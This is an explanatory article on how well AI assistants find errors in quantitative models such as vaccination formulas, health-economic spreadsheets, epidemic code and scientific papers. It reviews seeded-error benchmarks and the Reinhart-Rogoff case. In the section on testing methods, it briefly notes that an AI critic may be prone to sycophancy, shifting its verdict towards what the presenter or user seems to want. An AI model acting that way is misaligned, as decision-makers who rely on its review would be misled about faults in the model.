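# Can AI assistants help decision-makers tell good quantitative models from bad ones?

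## Why a bad quantitative model is hard to recognise

A quantitative model is a set of equations, code or spreadsheet formulas that turns inputs and assumptions into numbers for a decision. Finance ministries use such models to forecast tax revenue, health agencies to work out how much vaccine to buy, and company boards to estimate whether a new plant will pay for itself. The decision-maker, who has to act on the numbers, usually lacks the expertise to check them. The presenter, who puts the model forward, often has an interest in the result, as when a drug company wants the health service to buy its drug.

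The usual remedy is a second expert. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guidance on the quality of analysis, requires an "assurer", independent of the analyst, to review the work and report errors. *The AQuA Book* also acknowledges that suitable reviewers can be difficult to find. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, look like a possible substitute, because they can read a technical report in seconds and return a list of objections. The list's usefulness to a minister depends a good deal on what is wrong with the quantitative model, because some kinds of fault leave almost no trace in the document the minister reads.

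### What reaches the decision-maker

A model might estimate what percentage of a country's population must be vaccinated to stop an epidemic. Its inputs are numbers from elsewhere, such as how contagious the disease is. Its structural assumptions are choices about how the modelled world works, such as who mixes with whom. The calculation combines the two, and the output is a percentage. Somebody then writes in a summary that vaccinating 74% of this population will stop this epidemic. This claim about the real world is not part of the calculation, and it can be false even if the percentage follows correctly from the inputs and assumptions.

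The decision-maker mostly sees the output and the claim, perhaps with a chart and an appendix. The Government Analysis Function wants analysts to back these with a log that describes each assumption, quantifies its effect, and records who made it and who signed it off. It also distinguishes verification, which checks that the analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits the purpose for which people are using it. A model can pass verification and still fail validation. Outsiders often cannot attempt either check. In *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, counted 962 business-critical models on departments' registers and found no public information about 45 of the 75 it sampled.

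A model can also mislead through what its makers left out, even if every figure in it is right. *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy* (2025) gives the example of school closures, whose benefit decision-makers may overestimate if the modellers ignore the effect on pupils' mental health and nobody mentions it. *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?* (2025), a review of COVID-19 models, reports that several scholars count unclear assumptions, scope and intended use as ways for a model to fail, alongside inaccuracy.

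### One formula, four faults

The vaccination model is small enough to break on purpose. Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, give the standard formula. It starts from R0, the average number of people whom one infectious person infects when nobody is immune yet. If a share p of the population gets a vaccine that stops transmission in a share E of those who receive it, each case infects on average R0 × (1 − pE) others. The epidemic shrinks once that number falls below 1, which happens when p is larger than

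(1 − 1/R0) / E

With R0 = 3 and an efficacy E of 0.9, this is 0.667 / 0.9, or 74%.

Suppose the analyst makes a calculation fault, multiplying by the efficacy where the formula divides, and the model returns 60%. At that coverage each case still infects 3 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 1.38 others, so the epidemic grows. Somebody who knows the field might notice that, in the faulty model, a less effective vaccine requires fewer vaccinations, which is absurd. A minister sees only the 60%, which is believable and rather welcome because it means fewer people to vaccinate.

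An input fault is a wrong number in a correct formula. If the true R0 is 6 rather than 3, the country needs 93% coverage, and if it stops at 74%, each case infects two others. Mistakes of this size are easy to make. In *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021) report early estimates for the COVID-19 virus in different countries ranging from 2.0 to 6.5, for which the formula gives 56% to 94% coverage with the same vaccine. They also stress that R0 depends on the age of the population and how people behave, as well as on the germ, so a value that is right for one country can be wrong for its neighbour. To catch the fault, a checker has to look outside the model and find out where the 3 came from.

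The structural fault is harder to see because no term in the formula represents it. The derivation above works only if everyone mixes equally with everyone else. Suppose instead that a tenth of the population keeps mostly to itself and only 30% of its members accept the vaccine, while coverage elsewhere is 79%. The national average is still 74%, but inside the small group each case infects about 3 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.9) = 2.2 others, so an outbreak there grows. Fine and colleagues describe real clusters of this kind among parents who decide against vaccination and in some religious communities.

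Unequal mixing can also make the simple formula's answer too high. In another of their examples, each case in a high-risk group infects five others in that group, and each case in a low-risk group infects one other in its own. The simple formula gives a required coverage of 80% of everybody, but vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group alone would in theory be enough. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *The disease-induced herd immunity level for Covid-19 is substantially lower*, calculated that with R0 = 2.5 and realistic differences in social activity, herd immunity would be reached after 43% of people had caught the disease, compared with 60% under the simple formula. Their result does not carry over to vaccines given at random, because it depends on infection reaching the most sociable people first. A critic who says only that people do not mix equally is therefore right but not very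 useful to a decision-maker, who needs to know which way unequal mixing moves the number and roughly how far.

The last kind of fault is using a model outside its domain of application, which is the set of populations, places, periods and questions for which its assumptions hold well enough. Suppose the 0.9 comes from a trial that counted how many people fell ill, and the vaccine prevents illness but not transmission. Then no level of coverage will stop the epidemic. Fine and colleagues define E as protection against transmission for this reason. Whooping cough comes close to this case. *Mechanisms of natural and vaccine-induced immunity to Bordetella pertussis* (Borkner, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current acellular vaccines have an efficacy of 84% or 85% against severe disease but let vaccinated people pass the bacteria on, though much of the evidence on transmission comes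 from mice and baboons. If an analyst used 0.85 as E, checking it against the trial's result would not reveal the mistake, because the number is correct and the trial is sound.

To find this fault, a checker has to ask whether the trial measured the quantity that the formula needs. Comparing the 0.85 with its source doesn't reveal the fault, because the two match. That sets it apart from input faults, though the boundary is not sharp and one could count it among them, since the wrong E went in.

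Of these four faults, only the calculation fault changes the number in the report. If the R0 is wrong, mixing is unequal, or the vaccine does not block transmission, the report still shows 74%, just as it would with a sound model.

### Reinhart and Rogoff

The best-known modelling error in recent economics combined several of these faults. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which sorted the postwar years of 20 advanced economies into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP and averaged economic growth in each. Average growth was about 3 to 4% a year in the three lower-debt groups and −0.1% where debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians who favoured spending cuts quickly adopted the result. Paul Ryan's 2013 budget proposal to the US House of Representatives cited it as conclusive and cited no other source on how high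 debt affects growth.

Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, tried to reproduce the figures from the data that Reinhart and Rogoff had posted online, and could not. They got further only when the two economists sent them the working spreadsheet. A formula in it averaged rows 30 to 44 when it should have gone down to row 49, and so dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The press made a great deal of this. But the spreadsheet also left out the first postwar years of Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt, and it gave every country equal weight however many years it had spent above 90%. Herndon and colleagues recalculated average growth in the high-debt group with each of these features alone and in combination:

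| What the calculation includes | Average growth, debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All available data, every year of every country counting equally | 2.2% |
| The spreadsheet slip only | 1.9% |
| The omitted years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years and equal weight per country | 0.3% |
| Those two and the spreadsheet slip | 0.0% |
| All of these and a small copying error | −0.1% |

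The collapse in average growth comes from combining two features, the missing early years and the equal weighting of countries, and is largely due to New Zealand. No single feature has much effect alone. Without its early years, New Zealand had only one year left in the high-debt group, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Equal weighting then gave that year as much influence as Britain's 19 years of high debt, when growth averaged 2.4%.

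In *Errata* (2013), Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the slip at once. They found that correcting it alone moved the average to 0.3%, and that also restoring New Zealand's missing years moved it to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which of two historical data series they used. They contested the rest. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they denied selecting data to suit the conclusion, quoted another economist in defence of their weighting, and pointed out that they had always relied on medians, which a single odd year hardly affects. Their defence has some merit. Even Herndon and colleagues allow that consecutive years in one country resemble each other, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one New Zealand year, but they object that the 2010 paper never made this argument. The medians help Reinhart and Rogoff less than they suggest. In the published figures,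 median growth above 90% was 1.3 points lower than in the group below it, and Herndon and colleagues' recalculation cuts the gap to 0.6.

A critic that could only find wrong formulas would have found the row error here, and correcting it would have moved the answer by about 0.3 points. Most of the dispute was about choices that a competent person could defend. Neither side's averages can establish whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt. This structural question probably mattered most to a finance minister.

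### Two methods that return in the experiments

Much of the research on AI critics uses models from health economics and from policy evaluation, so two methods need explaining.

A cost-effectiveness model estimates what a treatment costs for each unit of health it adds, usually a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a state that patients value half as much counts as 0.5. The model divides the extra cost of the new treatment over the old one by the extra QALYs. If a drug costs £18,000 more per patient than current care and adds 0.9 QALYs, the ratio is £20,000 per QALY, and a health service that pays up to £30,000 per QALY would buy it. Now suppose that patients gained only 0.3 of those QALYs during a two-year trial, and the other 0.6 come from the company's assumption that the benefit continues for years afterwards. If the benefit stops when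 the trial ends, the ratio is £18,000 / 0.3, or £60,000 per QALY, and the health service should refuse. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the ratios differ only because of a structural assumption about a period that nobody has observed.

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a policy by comparing the change in a group that got it with the change in a group that did not. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) calls it the most widely used design in economics for drawing causal conclusions from observational data. A famous example, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) summarises, is David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, and Card and Krueger compared employment in fast-food restaurants there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, in February and again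 in November. Pennsylvania's change stands in for what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) writes the estimate as

(treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

and names the condition on which it rests, parallel trends: without the policy, the average outcomes of the two groups would have moved in parallel.

Nobody can observe whether the treated group would have moved in parallel with the comparison group without the policy, because the treated group did get the policy. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel beforehand, but *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) notes that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for the parallel trends assumption to hold. If a large employer opens in the treated towns in the month a job programme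 starts, the earlier trends can match perfectly and the estimate will still be wrong.

*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) describes a subtler difficulty, which is that trends parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another. In an invented example, youth unemployment falls from 20% to 17% in towns with a training programme and from 10% to 8% in towns without it. If unemployment would otherwise have fallen by two points in both groups, the treated towns would have ended at 18%, so the programme cut unemployment by one point. But one could just as well expect the same proportional fall in both groups. A fall of a fifth, as in the untreated towns, would have taken the treated towns to 16%, so the programme raised unemployment by one point. A presenter could honestly report only the first calculation, and a reader who has never heard of the second has no reason to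 ask for it.

### How researchers test an AI critic

To measure how well a human or AI critic finds errors in a model, we need to know all the errors it contains, and nobody has a complete list for a real model. The most common workaround is to plant mistakes, called seeded errors, and count how many the critic reports. Britain's energy department already does something similar with people, using a deliberately sabotaged model in its quality assurance training.

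Suppose an experimenter plants 20 errors in a spreadsheet and an AI raises 25 flags, 15 of which point to planted errors. Its recall, the share of the errors present that it found, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its precision, the share of its flags that point to real errors, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. This precision figure assumes that the other ten flags are false positives, raised where nothing is wrong, but some may point to mistakes that were already in the spreadsheet. Both figures matter, because an AI that flagged every cell would have perfect recall but low precision. They matter more for a minister, who cannot tell which ten flags to discard, than for an analyst, who can check all 25.

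Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a careful test of this kind in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They had an AI plant 357 errors in 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers. The errors were in citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters, and each was at one of three levels from subtle to blatant. The AI reviewers received four copies of each paper, three with a few planted errors and one clean copy with none. Three language models from different companies then judged whether each review had caught each planted error. A separate check sorted the reviewers' objections to the clean copies into false positives, unclear cases and real errors in the original papers. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Many tests don't measure false positives. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that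 the best system caught 71, but did not measure how many mistaken objections a reader would have had to check to find those 71.

Seeded errors are also skewed towards faults that are easy to plant. Changing a digit takes a second, but planting a false structural assumption may mean rebuilding the model around it, and showing a sound model used outside its domain means inventing a situation in which it does not hold. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally. Planting errors in a paper also does not reproduce a meeting in which the presenter has already told everyone that the model is excellent. That difference matters if the AI is prone to sycophancy, a tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want.

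The alternative is to compare the AI's criticisms with those of experts who reviewed the same model. Health economics has unusually good material for this, because an independent academic team, called an external assessment group (EAG), critiques each company's model for NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service. These critiques cover real faults, including the contestable choices that seeding tends to miss. But they are a less definite standard than seeded faults, because experts overlook things and disagree with each other, and an AI loses marks for raising a good point that their report omits.

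Results also depend on what the AI can see. It may have only the written report, or it may also have the working files, meaning the spreadsheet or code. If it acts as an agent, a language model that takes several steps on its own, it may also be able to run those files, change an input to see what happens, and fetch the sources behind the numbers. In the vaccination example, a reader can find the calculation error in the report if the formula is printed beside the result of 60%. If the report gives only the result and describes the method in words, somebody has to open the file. Checking that R0 = 3 is right for this country requires outside sources. No reader of Reinhart and Rogoff's article could have found the row error until the spreadsheet became available.

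Zubeldia and colleagues provide some evidence that tools help AI find errors in papers. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of the planted numerical errors when it only read the paper, and 91% with the same instructions when it could also write and run code. For misused citations, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 47%, while no other system caught more than 27%. Retrieval gave no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, apparently because the models already knew the literature. None of this required the original authors' data or code. The AI recalculated from numbers printed in the paper, and a decision-maker's assistant can do no more than that when the presenter shares a report but not the spreadsheet behind it.

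## Finding calculation errors in spreadsheets and code

If the presenter shares the spreadsheet or code as well as the report, an AI can check the calculations. Most tests of this come from health economics, where drug companies and consultancies build cost-effectiveness models in Excel that can exceed 100,000 cells, and a manual check takes days. The studies are short conference abstracts that leave out much of the detail, and several are by firms with an interest in the tool.

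### Reading formulas and changing inputs

An AI checks a working model with two kinds of test. In white-box testing, it opens the file with a short program and reads the formula in each cell. It looks for breaks in a pattern, such as a typed number in the seventeenth cell of a row of 40 yearly cost formulas. It also follows references to check, for example, that a cell labelled "drug cost" points to the drug's price. In black-box testing, the AI ignores the formulas, changes an input, recalculates the workbook and compares the output with the result that any sound model must give. For example, QALYs are years of life weighted by numbers called utilities, so if every utility is set to zero, the total must be zero QALYs.

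Setting every utility on a workbook's input sheet to zero should produce zero QALYs. Suppose patients spend an average of two years in a state with a utility of 0.5, and the analyst has typed 0.5 into a formula instead of linking to the input sheet. The workbook will still return 2 × 0.5 = 1 QALY, which reveals the error. If the formula is linked correctly but the input sheet has 0.6 where the source has 0.5, the workbook will pass the test, because setting the utilities to zero overwrites the wrong value.

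ConnectHEOR, a London consultancy, has built an agent that does both kinds of test. *AI Agent for Automated Quality Check of MS Excel Based Cost-Effectiveness Models* (Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent goes through a checklist. For each item, it works out how a sound model should behave and whether the item applies, and plans which sheets and cells to read. It then extracts values, changes dropdown settings or parameters, and recalculates. In one workbook, it found that the probabilities of moving between health states did not add up to one, which means that the model loses or gains patients. The error appeared only for certain subgroups, so somebody who opened the file at its default settings would probably have missed it.

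Black-box tests are easy to automate, and the language model's part in them can be small. In *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?*, Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues (2025) applied 13 checks from NICE's internal checklist to a NICE model of two asthma treatments. Ordinary code changed the parameters, and OpenAI's o4-mini compared each result with an outcome the researchers had specified in advance. The asthma model passed 12 checks and failed the other only because the user had not updated all the default utilities in its lookup tables. It passed that check once they were corrected.

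The asthma model had already been through NICE's normal quality assurance, so it may have had no errors left to find. A checker that approved everything would have appeared to perform nearly as well. The only evidence that this one could detect a discrepancy is that it flagged the incomplete lookup tables.

A model can also pass such tests and still be wrong. In *AI-Driven ISPOR-SMDM Validation of an Excel-Based Cost-Effectiveness Model* (Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues, 2026), an AI system checked a model of the drug semaglutide for a liver disease. The model passed all 25 of its built-in checks and all 11 extreme-value tests. But when the system reviewed the model's structure, it found two errors. The model listed as an input that 12% of patients stop treatment each year, but never used that figure in the calculation. It also counted the drug's cost for every living patient, when only those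 at two stages of the disease should have been taking it. Setting all costs to zero can't reveal the second error, because the total is zero no matter which patients are counted. Changing the 12% would have revealed the first, because the results would have stayed the same, but evidently none of the 11 tests did that.

A workbook's own "all checks OK" indicator is even less reliable. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tested AI agents at building financial spreadsheets, found dozens of workbooks where this indicator could show "OK" while some of the checks it summarizes were broken.

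### What running the model adds

*Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent?* (Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest between ConnectHEOR's agent, two senior health economists and an off-the-shelf language model that could not run the workbook. The organisers planted 20 errors in each of two large workbooks, one for a rare disease and one for a cancer of the womb. Some errors were wrong numbers, broken references or untidy practice, and ten were logic errors that show up only on recalculation. The economists reviewed separately and then agreed on a joint list. The session lasted five hours, and a panel then scored every flag without knowing who had raised it.

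| Reviewer | Errors found, of 40 | Recalculation errors found, of 10 | Precision | Flags (estimate) | False positives (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectHEOR's agent | 38 | 9 | 85% | 45 | 7 |
| Two senior economists | 22 | 5 | not reported | – | – |
| Off-the-shelf language model | 18 | 2 | 31% | 58 | 40 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming each correct flag points to a different planted error. For example, 18 correct flags at 31% precision means about 58 flags in all. Somebody who needs ten minutes to check a flag would spend nearly ten hours on the off-the-shelf model's list, almost seven of them on false positives, and would still miss 22 errors. Checking the agent's list would take seven and a half hours, including just over one hour on false positives.

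ConnectHEOR built the agent and ran the contest, so the 95% recall is probably an overestimate. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit hurt the economists' performance. In the firm's earlier test, human reviewers found 80% of the planted errors.

The off-the-shelf model found 16 of the 30 errors that did not depend on recalculation, and the economists found 17. It did clearly worse than them only on the other ten, which suggests that its main handicap was being unable to run the workbook. The comparison with the agent is harder to interpret, because the agent also had a checklist.

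Research on scientific papers also suggests that computing works better than reading when there is a definite rule to check. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, planted 553 faults in tables of published results and wrote the papers' claims as small programs that checked, for example, whether one method beat another on four named datasets. The programs caught all 553 faults and raised no false alarms on 19 sound tables. An AI judge with the same evidence caught 342, and one with a calculator caught 319. However, somebody has to turn each claim into a program first, and only 54 of 243 claims in existing papers could be faithfully translated and tied to evidence.

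Rule-based checks also miss errors that are consistent across the files they compare. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a program that traced each reported number to its source files caught all 49 reports that disagreed with those files, but none of 25 false results that were the same in the report, the results file and the log. An AI that read the material flagged 23 of those 25. This suggests checking a cost-effectiveness model with both code, to test whatever must hold exactly, and an AI, to look for anything that seems wrong.

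### Valid formulas with believable numbers

In *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, Ribes, Szende and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy Genesis Research Group made 72 copies of a real cancer model and planted one error in each. The model had 24 sheets and about 91,000 formula cells. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every copy three times, with simple instructions and no extra tools. This setup is much closer than ConnectHEOR's agent to what a minister's adviser might use with a few hours to check a workbook.

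Claude found 58 of the 72 planted errors (81%) in at least two of the three rounds. It caught nearly all the errors in calculation logic and syntax, and nearly all the typed numbers that had replaced formulas. It did worst on transcription and unit errors. The median review flagged eight cells, but each workbook held only one planted error, so most flags presumably pointed to something else.

In all 14 misses, the cell contained a valid formula that returned a believable number. An AI that has only the workbook must rely on clues inside it, such as an error message, a total that does not add up, or a formula that differs from its neighbours. Reinhart and Rogoff's row error left such a clue, because five more countries were listed directly below the range that the formula averaged.

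The missed errors left no visible sign in the spreadsheet. Some were values that could only be checked against the original source, such as a monthly cost of £2,410 copied as £2,140. Others were wrong labels or units that had no visible effect, or errors in isolated cells with no neighbours to compare. In the remaining cases, a formula pointed to the wrong cell, but that cell also held a plausible number. Black-box tests would not help much with the miscopied values, for the same reason that setting the utility to zero did not reveal the error in the 0.6 figure. Ribes and colleagues expect that the AI would miss fewer errors if it had the source documents, but they did not test this.

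Errors that people or AI systems make by accident may also be harder to find than planted ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared the two on 42 chip designs, which are a kind of code. Twelve AI reviewers together missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 bugs that an AI had made while writing the same designs. A planted change such as a swapped operator stands out more than an accidental bug in otherwise coherent code. Both miss rates are low, and chip design is very different from health economics, but any test that relies on planted errors may overstate how well AI finds accidental ones. The reviewers also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs.

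*Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models* (Verhoek, Serip and Zhang, 2026) compared an agent with human reviewers on four models at the drug company AstraZeneca, the largest of which had 54 sheets. The researchers did not plant any errors. The agent, which ran Claude, followed an eight-phase protocol that the researchers had based on two established checklists. It raised every major and moderate problem that independent human reviewers had raised, and 95% of the minor ones. It also found problems the reviewers had missed, such as impossible limits on some of the probability distributions. Each review by the agent took 28 to 116 minutes and cost $1 to $15.

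The agent was scored against the human reviews, so the figures leave out any error that both the reviewers and the agent missed. There could be many such errors, since two senior economists working under time pressure in ConnectHEOR's contest missed 18 out of 40. Verhoek and colleagues also don't report how many of the agent's flags were mistaken, so their result is of little use for estimating how much work a reader would have to do to separate real errors from false alarms.

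### One review or several

Ribes and colleagues also put all 72 errors into a single workbook. Claude found 46% of them in at least two of three rounds, down from 81% when each workbook contained one error. It found 71% in at least one round, with seven false positives. With one error per workbook, counting errors found in any round had raised recall only from 81% to 89%.

Extra rounds therefore helped much more in the crowded workbook, where they raised the number of errors found by 18 instead of six. This is probably because a review stops after listing a certain number of problems, and the next one lists a partly different set. If so, a decision-maker whose assistant finds and corrects six errors in a bad workbook should ask it to check again.

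Real workbooks presumably contain more than one error and fewer than 72. Tracelight (2026), a company that sells spreadsheet software, planted 480 errors in 80 Excel models, an average of six each. Its own product found 68% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 found 37% and GPT-5.5 found 31%. The company has an obvious interest in this ranking. Still, the result for Opus 4.8 is a reason not to treat Genesis's 81% as a general figure for that model, since Tracelight's workbooks were larger and the errors different. Opus also produced more than 25 findings per workbook, but only about two of them can have been planted errors (37% of six is 2.2). Most of the rest were remarks on style, documentation and typed-in constants.

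Repeating the review catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, as Dong found with short general-purpose programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight, but after eight readings it had also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. The faulty programs were hard cases, because they had all already passed a set of visible tests.

On code for research problems in the natural sciences, both rates were higher. One reading caught 61.7% of the faulty pieces and wrongly flagged 19.8% of the sound ones, and eight readings raised these rates to 72.8% and 36.0%. In a model made of 100 such pieces, ten of them faulty, one reading would give about 6 correct flags and 18 false ones, and seven more readings would add about 1 correct flag and 14 false ones. Taking a majority vote over the readings, as in Genesis's main figure, is one way to limit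 false flags, but it lowers recall somewhat.

The wording of the task made an even bigger difference. When the instructions opened with the whole research problem, the AI flagged 68.7% of the sound pieces over eight readings, sometimes because a single step did not solve the entire problem. Rewriting the task to focus on the step reduced this to 36.0%, but also reduced recall from 87.7% to 72.8%. A decision-maker who uploads one sheet of a larger model and asks whether "the model" is right could easily get the same kind of useless objection.

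### Other spreadsheets, epidemic models and economic code

AI systems have improved quickly at spreadsheet work. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 systems a small profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors, and they found between 2 and all 12. Nearly all the systems failed on a harder set of four faulty formulas for classifying triangles. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) is much closer to real work. Its 100 debugging tasks use financial workbooks with an average of 21 sheets, and the AI has to repair the errors without being told where they are. The best system, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected 50% of the cells that needed changing but got only 12% of the workbooks entirely right. The benchmark sets a stricter standard than a decision-maker needs, since a correct warning is useful even without a correct repair.

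Newer systems still overlook things in large workbooks. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested AI agents on questions that professionals might ask about a workbook, and accepted an answer only if it was complete and contained nothing extra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 38.3% of attempts fully correct, 28 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the failures that the paper examined, the answer left out evidence that was in the file. One agent, for example, missed three tenancies that it could have found on a separate tab. The paper did not test error-finding, but an AI reviewer that overlooks a tab will also overlook the errors on it.

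Researchers appear not to have run a test in 2025 or 2026 in which they planted errors in epidemic simulators or economic policy models and counted how many an AI found. The nearest work on epidemics is *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026). Four versions of an agent reviewed 72 projects by statistics graduate students, some on the spread of disease. All four versions ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had different instructions, and they could read and run the projects' source code. Lee and colleagues compared the agents' reviews with those of fellow students and the instructor.

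In one project, recovered people were supposed to lose their immunity at a fixed rate, but the code applied that rate to the number currently infected. If 4,000 people have recovered, 100 are infected, and the rate is 1% a week, 40 people should become susceptible again in a week, but in the code only about one does. All four agents found this bug, which the human reviewers missed. The code also added these people to the susceptible group without removing them from the recovered group, so the population grew. Only two agents noticed that, and one of the other two proposed an incorrect fix.

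A black-box test would catch the growing population. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes epidemic simulators, uses such tests to check that the total population stays constant and that no group has a negative number of people. A model with the wrong immunity rate would pass both tests. The same paper found that adjustable parameters can make up for a wrong structure, so the model might even produce a believable epidemic curve. To catch this error, an AI assistant has to compare the code with the equations the modeller meant to use.

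Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, automated that comparison for physics simulations. Their program extracts the equation from the code and checks it against the intended one. Of the GPT-6 Sol simulations that ran without error, 68% solved the wrong equation. The method depends on an accurate statement of what the modeller intended, which a presenter may not have written down.

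The students' projects contained no planted errors, so there is no recall figure for the agents. On average, the agents raised only 32% to 36% of the problems in the human reviews, and many of the problems they missed concerned what the results meant rather than how the code worked.

In economic research, the closest experiments test whether AI agents can help reproduce published results. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), the best agent judged the reproducibility of social science papers with only 36.6% accuracy. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested coding agents on 54 papers and found that by 2026 they were becoming reliable at rerunning the original code and data. That saves a reviewer a lot of work, but an agent can reproduce a result without noticing that it is wrong. For example, rerunning Reinhart and Rogoff's original spreadsheet would produce the same mistaken figure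 of −0.1%.

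## Finding errors when only the written report is available

A decision-maker often gets a report and none of the files behind it. An AI assistant can then compare the report's statements with each other, redo any arithmetic and algebra shown, and look up the cited sources. It cannot rerun the model or change an input. Suppose a report says that a drug costs £18,000 more per patient than current care, adds 0.9 QALYs, and therefore costs £25,000 per QALY. Dividing the first number by the second gives £20,000, so the assistant can find this mistake without the spreadsheet. The assistant could not have found the unused input in the semaglutide model described earlier. A report on that model might list the 12% of patients who stop treatment each year among its inputs, and no reader could tell that the workbook's calculations never used the figure.

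Researchers have mostly tested this kind of reading on scientific papers. Like reports on policy models, papers combine formulas, tables and claims about other people's findings, but they are usually more fully documented. None of the experiments below involved a decision-maker who had to act on the AI's verdict.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

The most detailed test, by Zubeldia and colleagues, used 30 papers with 357 planted errors. One numerical error was a claim that a method ran 200 times faster, cutting the computation from 13 hours to 6 minutes, when a 200-fold speedup would cut it to about 4 minutes. The mathematical errors included flipped signs and missing terms. In the citations, a published estimate of 14.3% was misreported as 16.5%, and an upper limit as a lower limit. The general errors ranged from typos to abstracts that contradicted the rest of the paper.

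Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Six came from running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with each of two prompts: a one-sentence request for a referee report, and nearly 6,000 words explaining what to check and how. Two more came from running Opus 4.7 with the same prompts in Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs. The other four were three publicly available reviewers and Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves. The table covers eight of the twelve and shows the share of planted errors that each found.

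| Reviewer and instructions | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% | 51% |
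| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Code, detailed | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% | 73% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 77% |

The four columns for types of error cover only the astrophysics papers. Of the public reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 41% of the errors in those papers, and two small models built for reviewing found less than 3% in either field.

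Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found about 50 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini in both fields. A minister's adviser who tried only one chatbot could not have known whether it was the better or the worse of the two. Newer models have since appeared, so the ranking has probably changed, but such a large gap between leading chatbots is a good reason to try more than one.

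Better instructions closed part of the gap. They raised Gemini's total by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues got most of the benefit of the 6,000-word instructions from a one-page prompt that asked the AI to examine citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency, with a brief example of each. With that page, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, about the same as Skepthical. But the shorter prompt produced more false alarms. On the clean astrophysics papers, 17% to 27% of the three models' flags were false, compared with 3% to 6% under the detailed instructions.

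Access to tools helped only when the AI used them. Given the one-sentence request, Claude Code read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any code. It found 29% of the errors, while the same model without tools found 37%. The detailed prompt led it to write and run 21 programs, which is how it found 91% of the errors in numbers. But it never retrieved any of the cited papers, although it had access to the archive that held them.

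Skepthical is built to retrieve cited papers in every review. It picks out up to ten important statements that rest on a citation, downloads the cited papers, and uses a language model to judge whether each paper supports the statement. It then looks for up to three more statements that seem suspicious. This explains why it led at finding misquoted sources in astrophysics. When it missed one, it usually had not selected the statement for checking. Skepthical also tests equations with computer algebra, but the section of its reports on those tests identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors it found. Language models reading the whole paper found most of the others. A review took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41, compared with one or two minutes and roughly 50 cents for a single model.

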